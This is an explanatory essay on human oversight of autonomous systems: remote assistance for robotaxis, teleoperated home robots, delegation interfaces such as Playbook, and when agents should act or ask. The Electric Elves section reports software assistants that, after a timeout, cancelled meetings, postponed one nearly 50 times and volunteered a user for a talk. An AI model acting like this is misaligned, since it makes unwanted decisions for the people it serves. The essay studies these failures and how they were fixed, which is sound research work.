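Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a delivery lorry and can't determine whether the lorry is about to move. In remote assistance, a person looks through the car's cameras and answers its query or suggests a path around the lorry. The car still steers and brakes, and determines whether the path is safe. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. Remote driving is teleoperation, while remote assistance is a form of supervisory control in which the machine usually initiates contact.

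In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. Most of the others gave similar answers. At May Mobility, for example, the vehicle may propose an action outside its pre-approved behaviour for a person to approve.

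Tesla was the main exception. Its operators may drive a car remotely as a last resort, to move it out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

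The figures below are the companies' own, taken from their letters and from their follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The report doesn't describe any independent measurements.

| Company | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back | No |
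| Nuro | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No |

These delays matter much more for remote driving. If a picture takes 150 milliseconds to reach the driver and her command takes as long to return, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres during the delay, not counting her reaction time. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it travels about 1.3 metres. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that nobody has established a comparable threshold for remote assistance.

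A question such as "Can I go round this lorry?" usually has the same answer half a second later. The car can check the suggested path again before it moves, in case the answer has changed. In one example from Waymo, a car waited to follow a suggestion because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

### How much help do robotaxis need?

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo also withheld its ratio of agents to vehicles, which it considers confidential, but said that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles, though some will be parked or charging. Agents wait in a pool rather than each watching a group of cars, and the system sends each request to someone who is free and qualified to answer it.

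Seventy Waymo agents working around the clock provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so the agents had at most about 1.8 minutes per trip. That is too little time for a person to watch every ride from start to finish. But Waymo says that exchanges typically last only seconds. If each took ten seconds, the agents would have time for about ten per trip, so the staffing figure is consistent with either frequent help or very little.

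Waymo also says its cars resolve most of their questions before an agent replies, and that requests per mile have fallen. Outsiders can't check either claim from the published figures. Motional reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests its cars got better at passing obstacles, but a share of interactions can fall even if the total number of interactions rises.

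In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, including a visit of several days to one of its centres. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that the programme followed the industry's best practice and counted as assistance rather than remote driving. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it does not establish how often remote agents give wrong answers.

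### When the car believes a wrong answer

Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a case in Austin, Texas, shows the limits of this protection. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

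The car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer that it requested because it could not resolve the situation confidently. Waymo could reduce this risk by consulting a second agent or by making the car wait whenever it detects a school bus, but either measure would slow the car down.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent in the Austin case had an American driving licence, and whether a slow connection was to blame. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. About half its agents work in the Philippines, and they need a local licence instead of an American one. The agent who gave the wrong answer worked in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against the overseas centres, though it does suggest that even an agent in the same country can misread a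 scene.

The report found no federal standards for this work, and Markey planned a bill covering remote operators' location, delay, qualifications and reporting. California has gone further, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026). The department can now limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive, and it requires data on miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The state also has training requirements for remote staff, which Zoox said it meets.

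### Household robots with a person inside the headset

Objects in a home are often moved, and a robot has to cope with this. A company can wait until its robot can do so, or it can sell the robot earlier and have a person take over when necessary. 1X took the second approach when it opened orders for its humanoid robot Neo in October 2025. It offered owners remote help from its staff with chores the robot hadn't learned.

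Remote operation also produces training data. Suppose an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset uses a robot's arms to load a dishwasher. The robot records its camera images and her movements at each moment. Developers can then train a model to predict her movements from the images, so that the robot can eventually make them without her. One recording won't be enough, because plates and racks differ between kitchens, but each difficult chore she completes for an owner adds another. Robotaxi companies can do something similar, and Motional says that plans its agents have reviewed can become training data.

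This makes claims of autonomy hard to judge. A video of a robot loading a dishwasher looks much the same whether software or a person chose the movements. Even an accurate figure for the share of time a robot works autonomously can mislead. If a robot takes ten minutes to clear a table and a person takes over for 30 seconds to lift a wine glass, the robot was autonomous for 95% of the time, but without that help it might have broken the glass. A buyer would learn more from a list of the chores the robot finished in unfamiliar homes without remote help, and how often it failed. Markey questioned only vehicle companies, and household robots lack even that partial public record of delays and staffing.

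Privacy is also a bigger problem indoors. Motional's agents can see only through the car's exterior cameras and sensors, which are all they need to help it. An operator tidying a bedroom has to see the room, including any medicine or bank statements left out. The owner can reduce the exposure by approving each session, closing off some rooms or having software blur people's faces. But blurring faces leaves prescriptions visible, and the owner can't hide papers from an operator who has to sort them.

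Using the sessions for training makes this harder. May Mobility says that after a session ends, it doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to its agents, but a robot company that wants to learn from a chore has to keep some record of it, perhaps for years. It would make sense to ask the owner for separate permissions to let an operator in and to keep what the robot recorded. Otherwise, someone who only wanted help with the laundry may also have agreed to supply training data.

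### Why the machine must be able to wait safely

Remote help takes time and sometimes never arrives, so the machine needs something safe to do by itself in the meantime. A Mars rover usually stops where it is. Aurora's lorries are designed to pull off the motorway if nobody answers, and Motional's cars to come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection.

The office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that stopping when the connection fails shows how much the vehicles depend on remote staff. This is partly right. A car that pulls over because it can't get remote help keeps its passenger safe but doesn't finish the trip. The cars may be able to drive safely without help, as the companies claim, and still need a lot of it to provide a good service, which is another reason to want the missing figures.

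Stopping isn't always safe. Waymo's 2 mph tool exists because a car may stop in a lane of fast traffic. A household robot can put down a shirt and wait, but a two-legged robot carrying a pan of hot oil could fall over if it switched off. Before relying on remote help, its makers would need to give it a way to set down the pan and stand or sit securely.

The delay limits what the person can do, and the consequences of waiting determine how quickly she has to do it. A rover can stand still for a day, so its planners have time to simulate a whole route. A robotaxi blocking a street needs an answer within seconds. A remote agent is too slow to prevent most collisions, so the car has to react on its own. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. NTSB investigators found that a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed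 the car to the kerb.

Waiting for remote help is also more disruptive when many machines need it at once. A small remote staff can usually serve a large fleet because few cars need help at the same time. But if a power cut switched off traffic lights across a city, hundreds might need help with the same problem within minutes. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. A company that staffs for an average day needs a limit like this, or its cars may all stop safely at once and block the roads.

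## How can a supervisor give an agent more or less detailed instructions?

A supervisor can ask for the same trip in a few words or in many. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives an example of each. The short request is "Get me to LAX on Monday" (Los Angeles airport). The long one asks for a flight there on Monday, booked through a particular website because it is cheaper, preferably non-stop, with a car and a hotel. A subordinate who can act on the short request is more autonomous, because he has to make decisions that the supervisor makes in the long one.

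The long version also mixes requirements with preferences. The car and hotel are required, but the non-stop flight is only preferred. The subordinate should book a flight even if every one involves a change, but if no hotel has a room, he should probably come back and say so. An agent therefore needs to know which instructions are requirements and which are preferences.

### Five kinds of instruction

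In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller distinguishes five ways of delegating and gives the subordinate a duty to match each one. The architect could use any of them to have her assistant move Thursday's client meeting:

| What she gives | Example | What the assistant owes her | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Get the meeting moved to next week and my travel rebooked." | Achieve the goal by any available means, or report that it can't | The date, the message and the transport |
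| A plan | "Offer the client Tuesday at ten, then exchange my train ticket, then cancel the hotel." | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | The wording of the message and which train to take |
| Things to avoid | "Don't use Monday, and don't explain why the date moved." | Avoid them, or report that it can't | Everything else |
| Things to include | "The trip must include an hour at the building site." | Make sure they happen, or report that it can't | When to visit the site, and the rest of the trip |
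| A policy | "A time that suits the client matters most, then a low fare, then a late start for me." | Do as well as possible by the policy | Any date or train, if no other option does better |

The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the client doesn't answer the message about Tuesday. An assistant with a goal should try another date or ring the client's office, while one with a plan should report that it can't go on. The plan gives the architect more control over what happens, but she has to deal with the surprises herself.

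A goal on its own also allows bad ways of reaching it. If the trains are full, the assistant could book a 900-euro flight to get her to the meeting, so she needs to add a spending limit. A list of things to avoid isn't enough on its own either, because the assistant can avoid all of them by doing nothing. Miller treats the five methods of instruction as building blocks, and most useful instructions combine several.

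Miller includes a duty to report failure for every method except the policy. This makes sense, because some option always does best under a policy, even if all the options are bad. But it means a policy alone gives the assistant no reason to stop and ask.

In Miller's version, a policy can be a set of rules that each add or subtract some value, and the system compares the totals. Suppose the architect gives 3 points for the client's preferred time, takes off 2 if she has to leave home before six, and takes off 1 for every 50 euros. A meeting at ten suits the client, but it means an early start and a 100-euro ticket. A meeting at two doesn't suit the client as well and the ticket costs 150 euros, but she can sleep longer. The totals are

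ten o'clock: 3 − 2 − 2 = −1

two o'clock: 0 − 0 − 3 = −3

so the assistant chooses ten. If she had taken off 5 points for an early start, ten o'clock would have scored −4 and the assistant would have chosen two. Few people could say beforehand whether an early start is worth two points or five. Both options also have negative scores, so she might have preferred a video call, but nothing in the policy tells the assistant to suggest one.

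Policies are more useful when a supervisor has to give instructions long in advance and can't foresee what will come up. Miller's group built a policy-based system for allocating bandwidth on a battlefield network. A commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if they come from a reconnaissance task and concern data from a particular satellite. The system checks the commander's statements in order, usually starting with the most specific, and uses the first one that matches the request.

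Other people may have policies too. If the commander gives a request 0.7 and her superior gives it 0.5, the system can average them to get 0.6, or treat the superior's figure as a ceiling. The architect's firm could combine its travel policy with hers in the same way.

The amount of detail in the instructions is separate from how much the agent may do without asking. Miller treats these as two dimensions of delegation and adds a third, the resources the agent controls. The architect can give a one-line goal and still insist on approving every purchase, or give a ten-step plan and let the assistant carry it out unsupervised.

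### How Playbook works

Miller and his colleagues built several of these ideas into Playbook, a system for directing unmanned vehicles. According to *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002), each unmanned aircraft in Afghanistan was said to need four or five human controllers while in flight. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted one person to control five or more unmanned aircraft, perhaps while also flying a plane.

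A supervisor clearly couldn't direct five agents at once with five joysticks. Researchers took their model of delegation from team sports, where a captain can direct the other players while playing herself. She only has to name a play, because everyone has learned what it involves.

Playbook's equivalent of the team's training is a task model that the operator and the planning software share. The model breaks each task down into smaller ones. A ground attack, for example, must include flying to the area, attacking the target and flying out again. It may also include suppressing the enemy's defences, which must be done with artillery, a decoy or a supporting attack. The model also contains some rules about order. The aircraft must take off first, and if they assemble in a group, they must do so before flying to the objective.

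The operator starts by calling a play. In a prototype that Miller describes, the operator might choose "Airfield Denial" from three types of mission. She then has to pick the target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point on a map, because the software can't sensibly guess them. She can also choose the aircraft or leave that to the planner.

She could stop there and press "Finish Plan". Miller reports that an operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

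If the supervisor wants more control, she can open any part of the plan and add detail. She might have the aircraft fly to the area in formation, limit their altitude after take-off, and set some of the waypoints. She can do this for the outward flight and leave everything else to the planner.

Instructions have to stop at some level of detail. Miller and colleagues distinguish between the smallest task a person would want to command and the smallest task the software has to reason about. An operator may want to send an aircraft to a certain position, while the software has to work out the control settings that get it there. Similarly, the architect might want to choose a particular train, but she has no reason to specify which buttons the assistant presses on the booking site.

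The planner then fills in whatever the operator leaves open and checks that the result is possible. If she chooses a target that the aircraft don't have enough fuel to reach, the planner reports that it can't find a plan. Once the mission begins, a separate program makes small adjustments. Miller wanted future versions to keep checking during the flight and to warn the operator if, say, a headwind made the plan unlikely to succeed.

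The architect's assistant could have a "client visit" play. She would have to name the client and the week, and could add a hotel or a means of transport. If she asked to go by train, arrive by nine and sleep at home the night before, the planner could look for trains that arrive on time. If she had also given it the earliest hour at which she would leave, it might find that all of those trains left too early. She would want to hear about such a problem before the assistant wrote to the client, while it was still easy to fix.

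The prototypes accepted plans and things to include, but not yet goals or things to avoid, although Miller thought both could be added. In Playbook, "Airfield Denial" is the name of a plan rather than a goal, so the aircraft could fly the whole mission correctly and still leave the runway intact. Operators couldn't yet invent new types of mission, so they depended on whoever had written the plays.

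### Who should choose the level of detail?

In adaptable automation, the person decides how much work to hand over, while in adaptive automation the system decides. For example, an adaptive system might take over some of the work when the operator starts missing changes on her map.

In 2007, Miller and Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at George Mason University, proposed a theory of delegation in which the person makes this choice. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007), which Parasuraman co-wrote, summarises the argument that a system becomes unpredictable if it adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, and that this may outweigh the benefits of the automation. Suppose the architect's assistant notices that she is in meetings all day and stops asking her to approve messages. She is interrupted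 less, but she may finish her last meeting still thinking that she can reword a message the client read at noon.

Miller and colleagues had given another reason in 2002. They expected that a person who helps create and review a plan would stay involved and so know better what the vehicles are doing.

The argument for adaptive automation is that choosing how to delegate takes effort, and people most need help when they have no effort to spare. An operator who is trying to save one aircraft won't open a menu to change how she delegates the other four. According to *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, numerous studies of one person working with one robot have found that adaptive automation improved performance and awareness and reduced mental workload. Only a few studies have looked at one person working with several robots.

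Freedy and colleagues also consider the advantage of adaptive over static automation well documented, but Miller and Parasuraman weren't defending static automation. To find out who should choose the level of detail, researchers would have to compare a system that adapts itself with one that the user adapts.

Freedy and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the operator chooses how much of the mission to plan herself and the system selects the information she is likely to need. An on-screen helper, the "Courteous Intelligent Robotic Agent", suggests what to do next and points out urgent problems, and she can switch it off. They planned to test the design with two ground robots and a helicopter that clear a route of bombs, but the paper reports no results. Letting the system suggest changes for the operator to accept seems sensible when she has a few seconds to answer, but when she has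 less time, the designer still has to decide what happens if she ignores a suggestion.

### The RoboFlag experiments

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple form of Playbook using RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots and tried to take the flag of an opponent with the same number of robots. Depending on the condition, participants could call plays, send robots to points on the map (waypoint control), or do both.

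In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. Participants with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second experiment, participants did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they reported a slightly higher workload. This supports Miller's view that a supervisor should be able to give either loose or detailed instructions.

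The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa describes in more detail in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*. Depending on the interface, a command could be a waypoint, a play such as patrolling the border, or a "super-play" that set a strategy of attack, defence or a mixture for a group. It could go to one robot, to all of them, or to as many as the participant selected. Four of the interfaces were restricted. One, for example, only let participants send one robot at a time to a waypoint. The most flexible interface allowed any kind of command for any number of robots.

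With four robots, participants did better with the flexible interfaces. With eight, that advantage disappeared.

Furukawa, who also worked on the experiments, suggests that flexibility itself adds work. Before giving a command, a participant with the most flexible interface had to choose the kind of command and which robots to give it to. With eight robots, the effort of choosing may have cancelled out the benefit. Participants did report a higher workload with eight robots than with four. They also reported a higher workload with only waypoints than with plays, so plays seem to save effort even if choosing between them takes some.

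To check the explanation, Furukawa simulated an operator 1,000 times for each interface. The simulated workload was high for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots. But he had built much of the explanation into the simulation by assuming that an operator takes longer to decide when she has more options and has to step in more often when she has more robots. The first results also matched the participants' ratings poorly for the interfaces for commanding all the robots at once, and the match improved only after he changed one assumption. The explanation is plausible, but the simulation adds little to the evidence from the experiment.

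A supervisor with many agents probably needs good defaults more than a long menu of instructions. An architect with one assistant can spend a minute deciding whether to give it a goal or a plan. With eight working at once, she would want a few instructions that usually work and a quick way to change them.

RoboFlag doesn't settle the dispute about adaptive automation, since the participants always chose for themselves. It is also a game with simple rules and a clear winner, whereas people who write plays for real missions can't anticipate as much of what will happen.

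### When no play fits

Plays are most useful in the situations they were designed for. The architect's "client visit" play might be designed for clients with offices near a station. If a client wants to meet on a building site ten kilometres from the nearest station, the play will get her to the wrong place.

Playbook's developers later studied such cases in work the US Army sponsored. They worried that an operator who used plays might become complacent and call a familiar one without noticing that it didn't suit the situation. She might also be out of practice when she had to do the work by hand. They classified the ways plays can be missing or fit badly, and ran three experiments on some of these ways.

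Furukawa reports that in RoboFlag, the less flexible interfaces were more vulnerable when the automation was unsuitable or something unexpected happened. A participant who could also use waypoints could correct a bad play, which is a good reason to keep manual control available. But manual control helps only if the operator notices the problem, and a game experiment can't show how well she would steer after months of only calling plays.

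A supervisor can also adapt a play that nearly fits. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses the example of a "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run as far up the field as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. A captain can tell four players exactly where to run. She can also call for a Hail Mary in which she pretends to throw and then runs with the ball. This fake would be hard to explain from scratch, but her teammates already know the play she is changing. Likewise, the architect could ask for "the usual client visit, but with a taxi from the station".

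Miller points out that naming a play is very quick, adding detail is slower, and discussing the plan with the subordinate is slower still. But discussion helps the supervisor better understand what the subordinate will do, and it may also improve the result.

### What instructions leave out

People can leave much of an instruction unsaid because they share rules and priorities, which Miller calls the instruction's "backplane". In his example, a captain doesn't tell her players not to shoot their opponents, although shooting them might help a pass to succeed. Without a backplane, a supervisor would have to foresee everything that could go wrong, so giving instructions would become a form of programming.

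Some machines already have a small backplane. For example, an unmanned aircraft may return to a fixed point if it loses its control signal, or alert the operator when it has only enough fuel left to get home. Miller wanted designers to connect such rules to the supervisor's instructions, so that an aircraft would warn the pilot before starting a play that would use up its fuel reserve. Even then, he expected surprises where explicit instructions interact with unspoken ones, because the supervisor may be wrong about which assumptions are built into the machine.

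This is a larger problem for assistants that run on language models. They accept ordinary sentences, so nobody has to write a play beforehand, and the architect can combine all five of Miller's methods in one message. A language model has also learned a good deal about meetings and trains from its training text. But she loses the guarantee of a shared task model. In Playbook, she could look up what an "Airfield Denial" mission includes, but "Move the client meeting" has no such definition. She may assume that it includes telling the colleague who was going with her, while the assistant changes only her calendar.

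Freedy and colleagues noted that operators and robots in their system would share only the jargon and tactics of one field and wouldn't talk as freely as two people do, which removed a lot of ambiguity. If the architect writes "take the 7:40", she may be giving a step in a plan or just an example of a suitable train. If the 7:40 is full, the assistant should report back in the first case and book the 8:10 in the second. Similarly, "Tuesday would be good" could be a requirement or a preference. She could avoid both problems by writing "the 7:40 or nothing" or "Tuesday if possible", but she would have to notice the ambiguity first.

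### Planning together with a language model

The architect can reveal misunderstandings by having the assistant write out a plan before it acts. The plan works like a small task model for a single errand. If it has no step for telling the colleague, the architect can add one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment on this arrangement in which 248 people used a language-model agent for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one step at a time in a simulated environment. The researchers examined how involving users in the planning and in the execution affected their trust and the results they achieved with the agent.

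The agents could work well when they had a high-quality plan and the user took part in execution where necessary. But users easily misjudged how much to trust an agent whose plan seemed plausible.

The study links good results to the quality of the plan and to the user's part in carrying it out. It doesn't show that editing a plan improves the result, since a user's edits can make the plan better or worse. It also doesn't support the idea that seeing a plan is enough to give people the right amount of trust, because a plausible plan seems to contribute to misplaced trust.

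The architect's case suggests why. She can correct a plan where she knows something the assistant doesn't, such as that the client goes on holiday on Wednesday. But if the plan includes a train that doesn't run on Tuesdays, it will look as reasonable as a correct one, and she would have to check the timetable to find the mistake. She is more likely to discover it when the assistant tries to buy a ticket and can't. So it may be better for her to read the plan for missing steps and wrong assumptions, and let the assistant check the timetable.

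Playbook's planner had the advantage of testing a plan against things like the fuel supply before the operator relied on it. The engineers who checked Claude's route for the Mars rover could also run it through a detailed simulation. A language model can write a fluent plan without checking that any of it is possible. For the architect's errand, the assistant could at least look up the trains and the client's free times before showing her a plan, and mark any step it couldn't confirm.

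A plan is still useful after the architect has approved it. Miller describes anaesthetists who supervise several subordinates at once. They want to review each plan at the start and then hear occasional updates, but a subordinate may interrupt them if something departs significantly from the plan. The architect could likewise ignore everything that goes as expected. This works only if her assistant keeps to the plan or tells her when it doesn't, and her approval doesn't guarantee either.

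## When should an agent act, ask or hand back control?

The architect has approved a plan in which her assistant offers the client Tuesday at ten, exchanges the train ticket and cancels the hotel. The client replies that Tuesday is fine but suggests meeting by video. The plan doesn't cover this. The assistant could cancel the train ticket, ask the architect whether she still wants to travel, or leave the ticket alone until she reads the message herself.

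Control can pass between a person and an agent in several ways, such as approval or a timed veto, but the agent still needs a way to decide when to pass it. Researchers who study adjustable autonomy usually have the agent estimate the benefits and drawbacks of each option and then choose the best one.

### Comparing an action with a question

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how Horvitz's scheduling program LookOut decided whether to act. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or make an appointment. It could then open the calendar and fill in the details, ask whether she wanted this, or do nothing.

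Horvitz compares the options by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. If p is the probability that the person wants the action, then

expected utility of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The same formula gives the expected utility of asking and of doing nothing, each with its own two values. The values below are only illustrative and might describe the assistant's choice about whether to cancel the train.

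| Option | Value if she wants it | Value if she doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −4 | 5p − 4 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9p − 0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking the user before acting takes some of her time. Asking is therefore worth a little less than acting if she wants the action, and the lost time is the only harm if she doesn't.

Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.9p − 0.1 is above 0, which means p is above 0.11. Acting is better than asking when 5p − 4 is greater than 0.9p − 0.1, which means p is above 0.95. An assistant that is 80% sure should therefore ask. Asking would be worth 0.62, while acting would be worth 0 on average, because the loss from one bad cancellation in five equals the benefit of the four good ones.

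Now suppose the railway lets her reverse a cancellation within an hour, so an unwanted cancellation has a utility of −0.5. The expected utility of acting becomes 1.5p − 0.5, and the threshold for acting falls from 0.95 to 0.67. The assistant, still 80% sure that she wants the ticket cancelled, should now cancel it.

The values also depend on what the person is doing. A question is more disruptive than usual if the architect is giving a presentation. Once the disruption lowers the value of asking by a further 0.62, asking is never the best option, and the assistant should act above 0.8 and otherwise do nothing. Horvitz gives similar examples, in which the threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action does more harm, and falls when she is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm.

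LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes, or skip the calculation and set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read longer messages before accepting help with them, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when a message was long.

The agent could also do only part of the task. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the most likely week and let her continue by hand. The architect's assistant could similarly prepare the cancellation without submitting it. This would save the architect some work if she wants to cancel and cause her very little trouble if she doesn't.

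### When nobody answers

In this calculation, asking is a single step with a known value. But the architect might be on a plane when the question arrives, and the assistant then has to decide what to do.

LookOut waited for the user to answer, and waited longer if it estimated that she probably wanted help. If no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Withdrawing was good enough because nobody else depended on her answer, and she could still open her calendar herself.

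Handing control back to the user doesn't work when other people are waiting. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California began using Electric Elves, a system that gave each member a software assistant called Friday. Friday could postpone meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch. The hardest thing for it to judge was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user was usually the better judge of this, but while Friday waited for her to answer, her colleagues might be sitting in the meeting room.

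*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains what went wrong with Friday's original design. Friday recorded what its user chose in each situation and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. From these records it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The developers then made Friday act by itself after five minutes without an answer.

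Performance improved, but once the system was running day and night, there were some dramatic failures:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
- Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
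- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after the time limit ran out.

A simple time limit returns the decision to the agent that wasn't fit to make it. After five minutes without a reply, Friday had no more information than when it asked. The 50 delays had a different cause. Each was reasonable by itself, but Friday never accounted for their combined inconvenience to everyone else.

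### Planning more than one handover

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan beyond the first handover. They call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence in which the agent can give the decision to someone, take it back, or gain time by changing an arrangement with other people, such as when a meeting starts.

A strategy can be written as a sequence of letters, where H means the human has control, A means the agent decides, and D is an action that allows more time for the decision. The original Friday used H(5)A, which meant it asked the user, waited up to five minutes for an answer, and then decided itself. With HDHA, Friday would ask, postpone the meeting if no answer came, give the user more time, and decide only if she still hadn't answered. The strategy ends as soon as anyone makes the decision.

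The expected utility of a strategy is

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

where the integral runs over all times t from zero onwards. P(t) is the probability density of someone making the decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control then, and W(t) is the cost of having kept people waiting until then. So the formula averages the quality of the decision, minus the cost of waiting for it, over all the times when it might come.

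If the agent buys time at time Δ, it pays a price C and in effect moves the clock back by an amount V. The cost of waiting until a later time t is then

W(Δ) + [W(t − V) − W(Δ − V)] + C

This is the cost of the waiting before the postponement, plus the cheaper waiting after it, plus the price of postponing.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the strategies compare. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 6, and five minutes of waiting costs her colleagues 1. If she is at her desk, there is a 50% chance that she answers within five minutes. Asking and then acting is worth

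0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 7

which is better than the 6 that Friday would get by deciding immediately. If she is travelling and the chance is only 10%, it is worth

0.1 × (10 − 1) + 0.9 × (6 − 1) = 5.4

so Friday shouldn't bother to ask.

Friday could also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, at a price of 1, so that nobody has to wait in the meantime. If the user is at her desk, the chance that she answers in one of the three five-minute periods is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The strategy is worth

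0.875 × 10 + 0.125 × 6 − 1 = 8.5

which is the best of the options. With the travelling user it comes to about 6.1, barely more than deciding immediately. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. Buying time helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a user who is very likely to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who is very unlikely to answer won't use it.

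They also worked out that an agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer is greater than the benefit of getting the user's decision instead of its own. This point may never come if the harm grows at a steady rate and the user is as likely to answer in one minute as in the next. The agent is then in the same position after an hour as after a minute, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. Taking control back becomes important when the harm grows faster the longer the agent waits, as it does when a roomful of people are waiting too.

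The table gives some of the values they calculated for Friday, in arbitrary units.

| Meeting and user | Act immediately | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant in her office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
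| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge negative numbers come from an assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The other columns show that asking first at least doubles the value in three of the four cases. It makes no difference in the fourth, a large meeting where the user would only listen and is slow to answer because she is away from the department.

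No strategy was best in every case. Scerri and colleagues also generated random situations in which 3 to 25 people or agents could make the decision, and in 70% of them the best strategy transferred control more than once. It was usually best to give the decision to whoever would make it best and leave it there if waiting did very little harm, or to ask briefly and then act if the harm grew quickly.

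### What the revised assistants achieved

The developers rebuilt Friday's decisions about meetings as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent may be in, the probability that each action leads from one to another, and the reward or penalty at each step. An algorithm then calculates the best action in every situation. For each meeting, Friday's model had 2,800 situations, which differed in factors such as the time, the user's location and how often Friday had already postponed the meeting. The penalty for a fourth postponement was high enough to prevent it.

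Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays by itself. According to Scerri and colleagues, the revised assistants never repeated the serious mistakes listed above. A wrong cancellation carried a high penalty, so they asked first, and one long postponement scored better than many short ones. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

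This is encouraging, and months of daily use are better evidence than a demonstration. But the users belonged to the group that built the system, nobody ran the two versions side by side, and Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the decisions were the best possible. Some people also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Some disliked having it post their location on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) later drew lessons from the project about privacy and social norms as well as autonomy.

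Friday asked for the user's judgement most often when postponing a meeting would do moderate harm. If postponing would do little harm, Friday could decide alone because a mistake mattered little. If it would do a lot of harm, Friday could confidently rule it out. So an agent doesn't always ask more when mistakes are more harmful, especially if one of its options is clearly safe.

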